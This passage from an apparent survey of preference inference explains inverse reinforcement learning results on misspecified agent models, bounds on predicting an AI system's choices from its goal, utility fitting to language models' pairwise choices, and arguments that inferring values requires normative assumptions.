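Schwarzer and colleagues later avoided this problem by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of policies and rewards on Shah and colleagues' grid, for six kinds of agent, each with and without noise. Planning with the inferred rewards did nearly as well as planning with the true rewards, and the new method did at least as well as the learned planner in every case. This suggests that the earlier difficulty was caused by the planner rather than by learning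 from examples.

Their main experiments use a simulated robot arm. For each of 1,280 tasks, the network saw 100 demonstrations and the rewards of 10,000 states, and it then had to infer the reward for a new task from demonstrations alone. The score is 0 for an arm that gets no closer to the goal and 1 for one that reaches it:

| Task and demonstrations | Planning with the inferred reward | Planning with the true reward |
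|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point, shown by circling the wrong point | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Picking up and placing an object, shown the same way | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Picking up and placing an object, shown only by reaching towards the goal | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Methods that imitate the demonstrations scored zero or less on all three. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried arms that reach for a point displaced from the goal, in the extreme case its mirror image. An arm that reaches for the mirror image resembles the value avoider, and the network can learn to undo the reversal because the training data pair goals with movements. Different goals must lead to different behaviour, since no method could learn anything about the goal from an arm that always went to the same place.

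They prove that, with enough data and a good enough network, the inferred reward approaches the average of all the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probability. Planning for this average gives the best expected result, because the value of a plan is a weighted sum of rewards. But the average may not match any real person's reward. Suppose half the people in the training data who leave their umbrellas behind are like Nora and half are like Rita. The method will estimate that getting wet lowers the reward by about 5.6 for each of them. A helper who acts on this estimate in a downpour will hand everyone an umbrella, which leaves Nora 8 better off and Rita 0.75 worse off.

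The method also needs a lot of data for hard tasks. With 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the score fell to 0.50 for reaching and 0.02 for picking up and placing. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the robot might go, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the robot then pursued.

The larger difficulty is that people's rewards aren't known, whereas in a simulator the programmer chooses them. Kosoy had earlier suggested training a program on artificial agents with randomly chosen utility functions and then applying it to humans. A critic answered that humans would be far more complex than the training agents and different in many other ways, so the plan relied on strong assumptions about what would carry over to humans. The same objection applies to any training set in which the rewards are known but the agents aren't the ones the observer cares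 about.

### Mistakes that reveal preferences

An agent's errors can help an observer infer its preferences if the observer knows what the errors are. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a walker who could head for either of two rewards near a hole. A rational walker moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth. An optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows the walker is optimistic learns which reward is larger.

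*Mutual information* measures the difference. It is the number of bits that the policy π reveals about the reward θ:

$$I(\theta;\pi)=H(\pi)-H(\pi\mid\theta)$$

H(π) is the observer's uncertainty about the policy before seeing it, and H(π | θ) is the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew the reward. The second term is zero if the design always turns the same reward into the same policy. In that case, a design is more informative the more its behaviour varies with the reward. If the two rewards near the hole are equally likely to be the larger, the optimist's direction reveals one bit and the rational walker's reveals none.

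Alice's weakness for doughnuts works in the same way. If she didn't discount at all and walked straight to the cafe, the observer would learn only that she liked it better. Because she gave in at the door, the observer also learns that the cafe is worth less than three times as much to her as the doughnut. But the observer has to know k to work out this upper limit. If k were 2 instead of 1, the limit would be five times.

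Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, found a similar advantage in decisions made without full information. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose test for a dangerous disease is negative and never wrong, so we learn little from that decision about how someone weighs public health against individual freedom. People will disagree about whether to quarantine a traveller who has some symptoms and has not been tested, and we can learn from their decisions how likely infection must be before they would quarantine someone.

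Laidlaw and Russell's main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who doesn't need it and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who does. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)q from not treating. The doctor should therefore treat whenever q is at least c. An observer who knows q for each patient can find c from the value of q at which the doctor starts to treat.

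The number of patients needed depends on how many fall near that point. To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

patients, where p_c is the density of patients with probabilities close to c. If probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c is 1, and 74 patients are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If only a tenth as many patients are borderline, the observer needs 738. If every case is clear, with q always 0 or 1, p_c is zero. Laidlaw and Russell prove that in this case any method of estimating c can be wrong by at least ε half the time, however many decisions the observer sees.

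The doctor doesn't have to be perfect, and may look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which measurements she uses, the observer needs about as many patients as before. If not, the observer can still recover c under an extra technical condition, but the number of patients grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. But if the observer assumes only that the doctor's average cost is within some small margin of the best possible, even unlimited data don't determine c.

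The method also assumes that the doctor and the observer know the same probabilities. Suppose she starts treating patients when their true risk is 10 per cent, but believes that their risk is 20 per cent. Her real c is 0.2, but the observer will estimate 0.1. One use that Laidlaw and Russell propose is to estimate c separately for patients with and without insurance, to see whether the doctor applies the same standard to both. A difference between the estimates could mean that she cares less about one group, or that she misjudges its risks.

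### When the observer knows the goal

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far an observer who knows what an AI system wants can predict what it will do in a new environment. They assume that the system acts as if it had a *world model*, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and that it takes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume that the system is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where it was trained. The observer sees these effects, including the utility, which lies between 0 and 1.

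Bellot and colleagues give some support for the assumption that the agent has a world model. They cite earlier results, some of them their own, which show that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned such a model.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to make as many patients as possible recover. Its training data come to this:

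| Patient's blood pressure | Share of patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a certain range | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Outside it | 60% | 33% | 33% |

Now suppose all the patients take a second drug that brings their blood pressure into the range. B looks better, because everyone who was already in the range recovered with it. But those patients may have differed from the other 60 per cent in other ways, such as how much they exercised. The AI has never seen what happens when a drug changes the blood pressure of that 60 per cent, so grounding doesn't restrict its beliefs about them.

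If the AI believes that all of these patients would recover with B and none with A, it expects recovery rates of 100 per cent with B and 20 per cent with A. If it believes the opposite, it expects 40 per cent with B and 80 per cent with A. Its preference for B over A, measured as the difference in expected recovery, can therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observer can't rule out either treatment.

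When the outcome is either recovery or not, as here, the lowest possible preference for B is

$$\Delta_{\min}=P_B(z,\text{recovery})-P_A(z,\text{recovery})-\big(1-P(z)\big)$$

Here z means that blood pressure is in the range, and the last term is the share of patients the AI has never seen in that condition. If Δ_min is above zero, the AI won't choose A. With the same recovery rates but 90 per cent of patients already in the range, Δ_min would be 0.9 − 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, and the observer could rule out A. Bellot and colleagues prove that limits of this kind are exact for a change that fixes some variables at known values. That is, whenever the limit doesn't rule out a choice, some world model fits all the training data and leads the AI to make that choice. Watching the AI in several environments can tighten the limits.

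The observer can predict much less when the nature of the change is unclear. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will be different, its preference can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, whatever the training data. Telling it the new distribution narrows this a little. If it learns that 90 per cent of the new patients have blood pressure in the range, its preference for B is at least −0.55, so it could still favour or disfavour B.

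Some of the AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour even in the training environment. These include its beliefs about things that never happened, such as whether a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different social group. If patients in her group recover 70 per cent of the time under some treatment, the AI may believe that changing the group would alter this rate by anything from a fall of 70 percentage points to a rise of 30. The range always spans 100 percentage points and includes zero, so an observer can never establish from behaviour alone that the AI intends to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair.

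Behaviour does limit what the AI can believe about harm. Here, a decision harms someone if another decision would have left them better off. In the example, A cures 40 per cent of all patients and B cures 60 per cent. The AI may believe that B harms nobody, or that it harms everyone A would have cured, but it can't believe that B harms more than 40 per cent of patients.

Bellot and colleagues also loosen their assumptions to see how quickly the limits widen. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment can be off by a total of 0.1 in probability, its lowest possible preference for B falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI notices only differences in utility above some threshold, the observer can rule out a decision only when another is better by more than that threshold.

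The most important assumption here is that the observer knows the goal. The AI may have learned to pursue a stand-in for recovery, such as a particular test result. If the stand-in is present in at least 90 per cent of the cases where patients recover, the observer can still conclude that the preference for B is no lower than −0.64. If the observer knows of no link between the stand-in and recovery, the lower limit drops to −1 and the observer can't exclude any decision.

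## When the agent is not of the assumed design

Bellot and colleagues could calculate how far their limits widened because they decided in advance how wrong the AI's beliefs might be. Most observers adopt a standard design without knowing how far it is from the agent's actual design. They can still infer a preference, sometimes narrowing the possibilities to exactly one, but the result can be badly wrong.

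### An impatient agent taken for a patient one

An agent with a discount factor of 0.6 can take an item worth 1 to it now, or wait two steps for one worth 2. The later item's discounted value is only 0.6² × 2 = 0.72, so the agent takes the first. An observer who knows what the first item is worth but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would infer that 0.81 times the later item's worth is less than 1, and therefore that the later item is worth less than about 1.23.

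If the agent were noisily rational, the observer would get a single number instead of a range. With λ at 1, the agent takes the first item 57 per cent of the time, so the two options differ in value by 0.28. The observer solves 1 − 0.81x = 0.28 and gets x = 0.89, which reproduces the agent's choices exactly but puts the two items in the wrong order. A helper relying on this estimate, and able to hand over either item immediately, would choose the one the agent likes half as much as the other.

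Smaller errors have less effect here. Assuming 0.61 gives 1.93 for the later item, and assuming 0.7 gives 1.47. The order reverses only if the assumed value is above about 0.85.

### A definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes about the design an observer can afford. Let p be the design the observer assumes and q the agent's real design. The agent has reward R₂ and behaves as q(R₂), and the observer looks for a reward R₁ that would make p behave in the same way. The assumed design is *robust to misspecification* with q if every reward found like this is equivalent to the true one:

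$$p(R_1)=q(R_2)\ \Longrightarrow\ R_1\equiv R_2$$

The definition has three more conditions. The two designs must differ. The observer must also get an equivalent reward when p is correct, since otherwise p might succeed with q only because the faults of the two designs happen to cancel. Finally, p must be able to produce, from some reward, every policy that q can produce. The assumed design can therefore explain any behaviour the observer sees, so the theorems concern errors that the observer could not detect from a bad fit.

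Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Two rewards meet the lenient standard if they have the same best policies, and the strict one if they rank all policies in the same order. The strict standard matters to a helper who can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest. They prove that two rewards meet it exactly when they differ only by shaping, by a positive multiplier, and by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

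Suppose an observer who assumes design p infers a reward equivalent to the agent's own whenever that assumption is correct. Then p is robust to q exactly when an agent of design q always behaves as p would under some reward equivalent to the agent's own. By this lemma, to find which designs an observer can safely confuse, it is enough to find which changes to a reward produce an equivalent one.

### Which mistakes each design tolerates

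The assumption that the agent is a perfect optimiser fails the strict standard even when it is true, because many rewards share a best policy but rank the other policies differently. The assumption can meet the lenient standard, but only if the agent is exactly a perfect optimiser that takes every action tied for best.

Assuming the noisily rational design is more robust to error. The inferred reward has the correct optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. Suppose someone choosing among three drinks picks her favourite 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random between the other two, even though she prefers one of them. An observer who assumes the noisily rational formula will identify her favourite but wrongly conclude that she likes the other two equally.

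Under the strict standard, an observer who assumes this design can be wrong only about the sensitivity λ, because that error just rescales the values, and λ must be the same in every state. If a man chooses carefully at work and carelessly at home, an observer who assumes a constant λ will underestimate how much he cares about what happens at home. The observer will still find the man's best policy, but may rank his other options wrongly.

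Skalse and Abate treat the entropy-maximising design separately from the noisily rational one, although the two choose in the same way when there is only one choice to make. Their noisily rational agent values each action as if it will choose perfectly from the next step on. The entropy-maximising agent also counts the bonus it will get for varied choices later, as Clara did in the earlier calculations.

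Suppose one restaurant serves a single dish worth 1, and another serves ten dishes worth 0.9 each. With no discounting and λ = 1, an entropy-maximising agent adds ln 10 = 2.3 to the second restaurant's value because it offers a choice of ten dishes, so the agent goes there 90 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes the agent is noisily rational will conclude that each of the ten dishes is worth 3.2.

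| Assumed design | What is wrong | Best policies | Order of all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | The sensitivity | Right | Right |
| Noisily rational | The formula, though the agent takes the best actions most often | Right | Can be wrong |
| Noisily rational | The agent is entropy-maximising | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |
| Entropy-maximising | The weight on variety | Right | Right |
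| Perfect optimiser | Anything | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |
| Any of these | The discount factor | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |
| Any of these | The model of the environment | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |

The last two rows apply to almost any sensible design, because the proof requires only that shaping and moving reward between outcomes leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. Skalse and Abate found the result for the discount factor surprising, since researchers often choose the factor somewhat arbitrarily. They expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies, but their definition did not allow for degrees of error.

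### Measuring how wrong a reward is

Simply subtracting one reward from another is a poor measure of how much they disagree. Doubling a reward can move it a long way without changing the agent's preferences, while a very small reward and its negative are close together but rank every policy in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance called STARC that avoids both problems:

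$$d(R_1,R_2)=\frac12\,\left\|\frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|}-\frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|}\right\|$$

The bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of squares. c(R) is the shortest of all the rewards that differ from R only by shaping or by moving reward between outcomes. Dividing c(R) by its length removes the multiplier. If c(R) is zero, meaning that the agent is indifferent to everything, we leave it as zero.

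Suppose tea, coffee and water are worth 2, 1 and 0. The only shaping possible in this one-state case is adding a constant, so c subtracts the average and gives 1, 0 and −1. Here are the distances from this reward to some others:

| Tea, coffee, water | Distance | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0 | Same preferences |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.5 | Coffee and water swapped |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0.5 | Indifferent to everything |
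| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | Reversed |

If the distance between two rewards is small, optimising one guarantees little regret under the other. Regret here is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

### Loans at the wrong rate and bets at the wrong odds

The new distance gave a worse result than Skalse and Abate had expected. If the agent's actions affect what happens next, an observer who assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true of any error in the assumed model of the environment, even one about a single action in a single state. An observer could guarantee 0.5 without watching the agent, by reporting that it is indifferent to everything.

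A shaping change works like a loan. Suppose a reward adds 900 at one step and subtracts 1,000 at the next. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loan is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so an observer who assumes 0.9 can't tell whether the agent's reward includes it. With a discount factor of 0.89, the loan is worth 10, which outweighs any difference between items worth 1 and 2. If the agent's discount factor is actually 0.89, the observer may therefore infer a reward under which an agent with that discount factor would spend most of its time taking such loans. A smaller error can have the same effect if the loan is larger. With a discount factor of 0.899, borrowing 9,000 and repaying 10,000 is also worth 10.

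A wrong model of the environment has the same effect when rewards depend on chance outcomes. A reward of 100 if the bus comes and −100 if it doesn't averages 0 when the bus comes half the time, and 2 when it comes 51 per cent of the time. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where steps may slip. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any step to the right, and another gives −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. If an attempt to go right ends in each of the three rightward directions equally often, both rewards average 1. Without slipping, the first gives 1 and the second −1, so they favour opposite directions.

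These are worst cases, and they depend on rewards containing very large loans or bets. Few people would attribute such a reward to a commuter. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards might restore some guarantees, as long as the limit doesn't exclude the true reward. At the extreme, a wrong discount factor does no harm if the observer knows the agent gets a reward for only one kind of step, because a loan needs two payments.

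### Small errors in the observed behaviour

Observed behaviour may also differ slightly from what the assumed design would produce, because the design is slightly wrong or the observer watched the agent for only a limited time. Skalse and Abate prove that even these small differences can make the inferred preferences badly wrong, for any design whose behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. For example, a noisily rational agent with λ at 1 chooses tea 50.25 per cent of the time if tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee, and 49.75 per cent of the time if coffee is worth 0.01 more. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference, which puts it at the maximum distance of 1 from the true one.

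Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an agent this close to indifference is not much of a worry. They show that the observer can't exclude such agents by requiring the reward's numbers to be large, because values of 10.01 and 10 are large and describe the same faint preference. But serving this agent the wrong drink lowers its reward by only 0.01. The distance is 1 because it measures regret as a share of what is at stake, however little that is. The theorem no longer applies if the observer knows that the agent's preferences are not this faint, and not so strong that it almost always takes its best action.

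### When a better model gives a better answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they too began with a worst case. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an observer wants to know whether she prefers low or high numbers. She prefers low ones but greatly overvalues a narrow range next to 1. If the range is narrow enough, she picks from it less than once in a thousand times, so a model that leaves out this quirk is almost perfectly accurate. But if an observer using this model sees only one choice, and it falls in that range, he will conclude that she prefers high numbers.

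Hong and colleagues prove that one can construct such a person for any assumed model and any finite record, if the actions form a continuous range. The person must be biased at exactly the recorded actions, so the researchers consider this case unlikely in practice.

Their positive result limits the average error. Suppose a few parameters θ describe the reward. Let θ* be their true values, θ̃ the observer's estimates, π* the person's policy and π̃ the policy that the observer's model predicts for the same reward. Then

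$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^{*}\|^{2}\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{KL}(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

The right-hand side averages the divergence between the two policies over the states the person visits. The number c measures how sharply the probability of an action falls as the parameters move away from the values that best explain it. For any c, halving the average divergence halves the limit on the error, but a small c makes the limit loose.

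The result requires c to be above zero for both the person and the model. This roughly means that once a growing reward has made an action less attractive, further growth must not make it attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a small maze where this condition fails, though it seems natural for a taste for chocolate. In the maze, going up is best when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They warn that someone who relies on the bound where the condition fails could make a catastrophic mistake without knowing it.

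They tested the relationship in three grids of 8 by 4 squares. Reaching the goal was worth 3, a nearer waypoint was worth 1, and lava was worth 0 and trapped the agent. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time, and the correct discount factor was 0.98. Some simulated agents underestimated the risk of going astray and took too many risks to reach the goal, while others discounted too heavily and settled for the waypoint. The observer assumed the agent was noisily rational and inferred the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. In all three grids, small differences between the assumed and actual policies led to small errors in the inferred value.

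The theory alone would not have guaranteed this. Under Hong and colleagues' formula, the divergence in these grids could be as large as 500 when the discount factor is 0.97 instead of 0.98. The squared error can't exceed 9, so the theory's bound on it is informative only if c is above about 110.

They also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. The simulated players misjudged the engines or had not finished learning. Each estimate used 10,000 observations. Then 10 people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and mixed its behaviour into the observer's model in increasing proportions. The observer located the pad more accurately as its model became more like the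 real players.

This is good evidence that better models help when only one number is unknown, but it is less relevant to an observer who knows little about what the agent might want. Hong and colleagues assume that a single setting of the parameters fits the data best, which excludes the loans and bets that Skalse and Abate rely on. The impatient agent also had only one unknown value, which is why small errors in the discount factor did little damage there. Skalse and Abate object that a unique best fit is rare in practice, that parameters close together by ordinary distance can represent opposite preferences, and that nobody has shown how often the condition on c holds. Hong and colleagues had already listed the first two as limitations.

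Later work has not removed the need for such restrictions. Skalse extended the equivalence results to wider classes of designs and to rewards that must carry over to new environments. Villin and colleagues allow some extra error for a mistaken model of the expert, and this error grows only in proportion to how far the expert falls short of the assumed optimum. That is much milder than the worst cases of 2024, but their method requires a good deal of prior information about the reward, including how large it can be. Skalse doubts that anyone will ever have a fully accurate model of how people turn preferences into actions, because building one would require answering many of the main questions of cognitive science.

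### Can the behaviour show that the design is wrong?

A design can fail a test only if there is some behaviour it can't explain. The noisily rational design with unrestricted rewards can explain any policy that takes every action at least occasionally, because the logarithm of such a policy is always a reward that would produce it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that the recovered reward is still well defined when the agent has a different design, but it need not be the agent's own. More data would make the estimate more precise but no more likely to be right.

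Restricting the rewards makes it possible to test the assumed design. In the environment with 100 states and four actions, a policy consists of 300 independent numbers. A reward that depends only on the state consists of 100, so if the observer also fixes λ and the discount factor, the behaviour has to satisfy about 200 equations that it could easily violate. A value avoider would still pass the test, because the reversed reward also depends only on the state.

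Even when a test is possible, the obvious experiments may not be enough. Suppose the impatient agent always takes the better option, and the observer varies how long it has to wait for the item worth 2. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and a worth of 1.15 will predict every choice correctly:

| Steps to wait | Later item's true value today | Value in the observer's account | Agent's choice |
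|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.15 | Later item |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.04 | Later item |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.93 | First item, worth 1 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.84 | First item, worth 1 |

Longer delays don't help, because both columns stay below 1. It does help to offer the agent a different choice, between the more valuable item now and two of the less valuable item, one now and one at the next step. The pair is worth 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 to the agent, so it takes the single item, which is worth 2. The observer expects it to take the pair, because it estimates that the pair is worth 1.9 to the agent and the single item 1.15.

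Occasional mistakes by the agent would have exposed the error sooner. If the agent is noisily rational, its choices imply that the later item is worth 1.33 when the wait is one step and 0.89 when it is two, and no single value fits both.

A failed prediction shows that something in the observer's account is wrong, but not which part. The observer could correct the discount factor, or keep it and suppose that the agent tires of the less valuable item after having one. If the reward may depend on everything that has happened before, the observer can always keep the discount factor and change the reward instead.

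*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* separates three kinds of evidence that travel researchers often conflate. Trips left out of the training data test whether a model predicts the behaviour of the same travellers on the same network. Trips on another network, or by other travellers, test whether it generalises. To test whether it has recovered what travellers want, researchers need data from simulated travellers whose preferences they set, or interventions such as a new toll, though even a real toll would not reveal that a traveller is a value avoider.

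### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues applied a test of fit to the choices of large language models in *Utility Engineering* (NeurIPS 2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and told each model to choose by answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

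They fitted these frequencies with a random-utility model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x), and its utility on any one occasion varies around that average with variance σ²(x). The model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment:

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 1, the probability of choosing the first is 76 per cent.

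The test is demanding because 500 averages and 500 variances have to account for about 9,000 pairs. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0 per cent of the held-back pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. The fit was generally better for models that scored higher on a general test of knowledge, with a correlation of about 0.76. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle of preferences.

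Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Their results rule out the possibility that the answers are noise, but don't show that the models are trying to bring about the outcomes with high fitted utilities. A model that predicts which outcome a typical person or a polite assistant would choose could give equally orderly answers. We could try to distinguish these explanations by giving a model tasks in which its actions bring about the outcomes and checking whether it acts as the utilities predict.

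The way researchers ask the questions also affects what the utilities mean. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome exactly half the time once researchers combine the results from both orders of the options, so it looks indifferent when it may just have a habit. Forcing a choice turns a refusal to compare two outcomes into a preference or a tie. The fitted averages will also include any bias unrelated to the model's preferences, such as one towards outcomes that sound important, as *Attention Limited Reward Learning* argued about people.

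The researchers asked about lotteries as well as simple pairs, for example an even chance of $100 or nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes, as it would for an agent that maximises expected utility. This further prediction could have failed, but a value avoider with the opposite utilities would also satisfy it.

The researchers also trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, on some of the models. The probes had to predict an outcome's utility from the activity it produced. They did little better than chance in the smallest model, but in the largest they predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. So the larger models carry information about the ranking internally. But the researchers trained the probes on the same choices, and a linear probe that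 can estimate a utility can estimate its negative equally well.

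## What could justify the choice of design

An observer who finds a ranking of outcomes inside a network must still decide which end the network favours. That decision is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that every method of inferring preferences must start with some normative assumptions.

A few assumptions can exclude pairs that no amount of further observation could. Suppose the observer assumes that the commuter is right to cycle on dry days and wrong to take the bus in a drizzle. The assumption about the drizzle excludes the indifferent and greedy pairs, under which she never makes a mistake. The assumption about dry days excludes the reversed greedy pair, under which everything she does is a mistake, and the reversed version of the endorsed pair, under which she hates exercise. But the observer still doesn't know whether she is right to take the bus in a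 downpour, or whether she is in the right job. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that some minimal set of assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from enough data, but they left the search for it to later work.

They think people already hold such assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree, even though the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines.

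### How people read one another

Many people reject the theorem when they first hear it, because they seem to do what it rules out. Someone watches a friend, guesses what she wants, hears her confirm it, and predicts what she does next. Armstrong's explanation is that humans evolved with nearly the same mental equipment. Roughly, each person has an empathy module E, which turns someone's behaviour into an estimate of what they want, and a prediction module, which turns that estimate into a forecast. If Ann and Ben both watch Carol, then

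$$E_{\text{Ann}}(h)\approx E_{\text{Ben}}(h)\approx E_{\text{Carol}}(h^{*})$$

Here h is Carol's visible history and h* is the history she knows from the inside, including her own thoughts. The two modules agree because they are alike, and the forecasts succeed because the modules evolved together. Carol's confirmation therefore shows that she shares Ann's assumptions about minds, not that Ann could have done without them.

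Armstrong gives three reasons why this ability is hard to give to a machine. One is that it works only in typical situations, and would start to fail with people who had altered their own minds or merged with machines. He counts even the aliens in *Star Trek* as typical, since they are exaggerated modern humans.

People also find it hard to write programs for things they do easily. Chess masters could not simply write down how they play, and people rely far less on explicit rules to read a face than to play chess.

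Finally, the modules differ somewhat between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In Armstrong's summary, Americans pointed more to the person's character and Indians more to the circumstances. In a 1974 study, participants disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even people's judgements of their own values can depend on the order of the questions. If an observer asks people where they go wrong, their answers will therefore depend partly on when and how the observer asks.

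Programmers often supply normative assumptions without noticing. Someone building a clickbait detector collects examples of clickbait, trains a network on them, and adjusts the settings until the results look right. Each example reflects the programmer's judgement that readers would click on the article but wouldn't really want to read it. Armstrong doesn't object to this, but he expects such detectors to work badly in new situations, where the programmer's judgement is less reliable.

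In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes extracting the assumptions people already use to infer each other's preferences and giving them to a machine. The machine could then infer anyone's preferences, not just those of one person. A critic objected that behaviour no more determines how a person interprets others than it determines that person's preferences. Armstrong conceded that extracting the assumptions is no easier than learning preferences, but thought both problems were soluble. Another reader suspected that people understand others by simulating them with their own brains. If so, the shared assumption may be little more than "other people are like me", which is of no use to a machine.

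### Could an outsider learn to read human minds?

Armstrong explores the problem with a story about an alien who studies humans. The alien notices that people talk differently in public than in private, and differently when emotional than when calm. Her own species means what it says in public under strong emotion, so she assumes humans do too. She has plenty of evidence for this. Humans praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, and their servile behaviour matches the praise.

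She is hard to correct. If people calmly explain the mistake to her in private, she discounts the explanation because it is private, calm talk. If they decide to shout it in public instead, it seems staged, so she concludes that staged outbursts are insincere too. She is right about this, because the people shouting are following a plan they made calmly, but adding this accurate point to her theory makes the theory as a whole harder to correct.

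One reader found her confidence implausible and expected a careful observer to remain very uncertain. Armstrong answered that she might predict human behaviour better than humans do, so ordinary evidence would give her no reason for doubt. Another reader said that a machine would need labelled examples of good and bad outcomes in any case, and that these would teach it which statements to trust. This supports Armstrong's argument, because the labels are assumptions that come from outside the observations. Nobody knows whether a few labels would be enough.

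Kosoy is more optimistic. She imagines thousands of brilliant people studying a cooperative alien species for generations, and thinks they would eventually understand its values. She argues that if outsiders could never know a species' values, one human could never know another's. If these people then studied a second species and a third, their work would come to resemble the discovery of physical laws, which she believes a program could in principle automate.

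But the scientists in Kosoy's example are human and would rely on their own assumptions about how to infer what others think and want. Their success would show that the two species' assumptions were similar enough for this to work, and a program without any such assumptions might fail. The scientists might also be as confident and as mistaken as Armstrong's alien.

### Looking inside the agent

A reader suggested to Armstrong that a perfect simulation of a brain ought to contain the person's preferences, since people seem to know their own. Armstrong agreed that access to the brain would help. An observer could label one part a pleasure centre and another part memory. The observer would still need a source for some labels, but probably for fewer than without that access.

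The theorem concerns policies, and two programs with the same policy can work differently inside. Armstrong and Mindermann use this fact in an appendix to illustrate one normative assumption. Alice is playing poker with Bob and must call or fold. She has a full house, and only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold would beat it, but Bob has been playing as if he has that pair. Alice calls. She may want money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may want Bob, expect to lose because he seems confident, and hope that letting him win will flatter him. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

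Her program might settle it:

| | How it estimates Alice's chance of winning | When it calls | In this hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | From the cards | If the chance is above one half | The estimate is high, so it calls |
| Second program | From Bob's behaviour | If the chance is below one half | The estimate is low, so it calls |

Alice seems to want money if she runs the first program, and to want Bob if she runs the second. If Alice is human, we could also watch what she does in other circumstances, such as after a glimpse of Bob's cards. But Armstrong points out that an Alice who wants love could still act like a money-lover in every situation. We dismiss this possible Alice because she doesn't fit our idea of a human, which is already a normative assumption.

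The inference from the program depends on its variables meaning what their names suggest. Suppose someone renames the estimate in the second program to x. The program makes x low when Bob looks confident, and calls when x is below one half. The same code now has two readings. If x is Alice's chance of winning, she wants to lose. If x is Bob's chance of winning, she wants money and takes his confidence for a bluff. The question of what a symbol inside a mind or program refers to is an old one in philosophy, known as *symbol grounding*. An observer could check whether x rises with Alice's wins or with Bob's. But on the second reading she misjudges Bob, so x could fail to track his wins even if that reading is correct.

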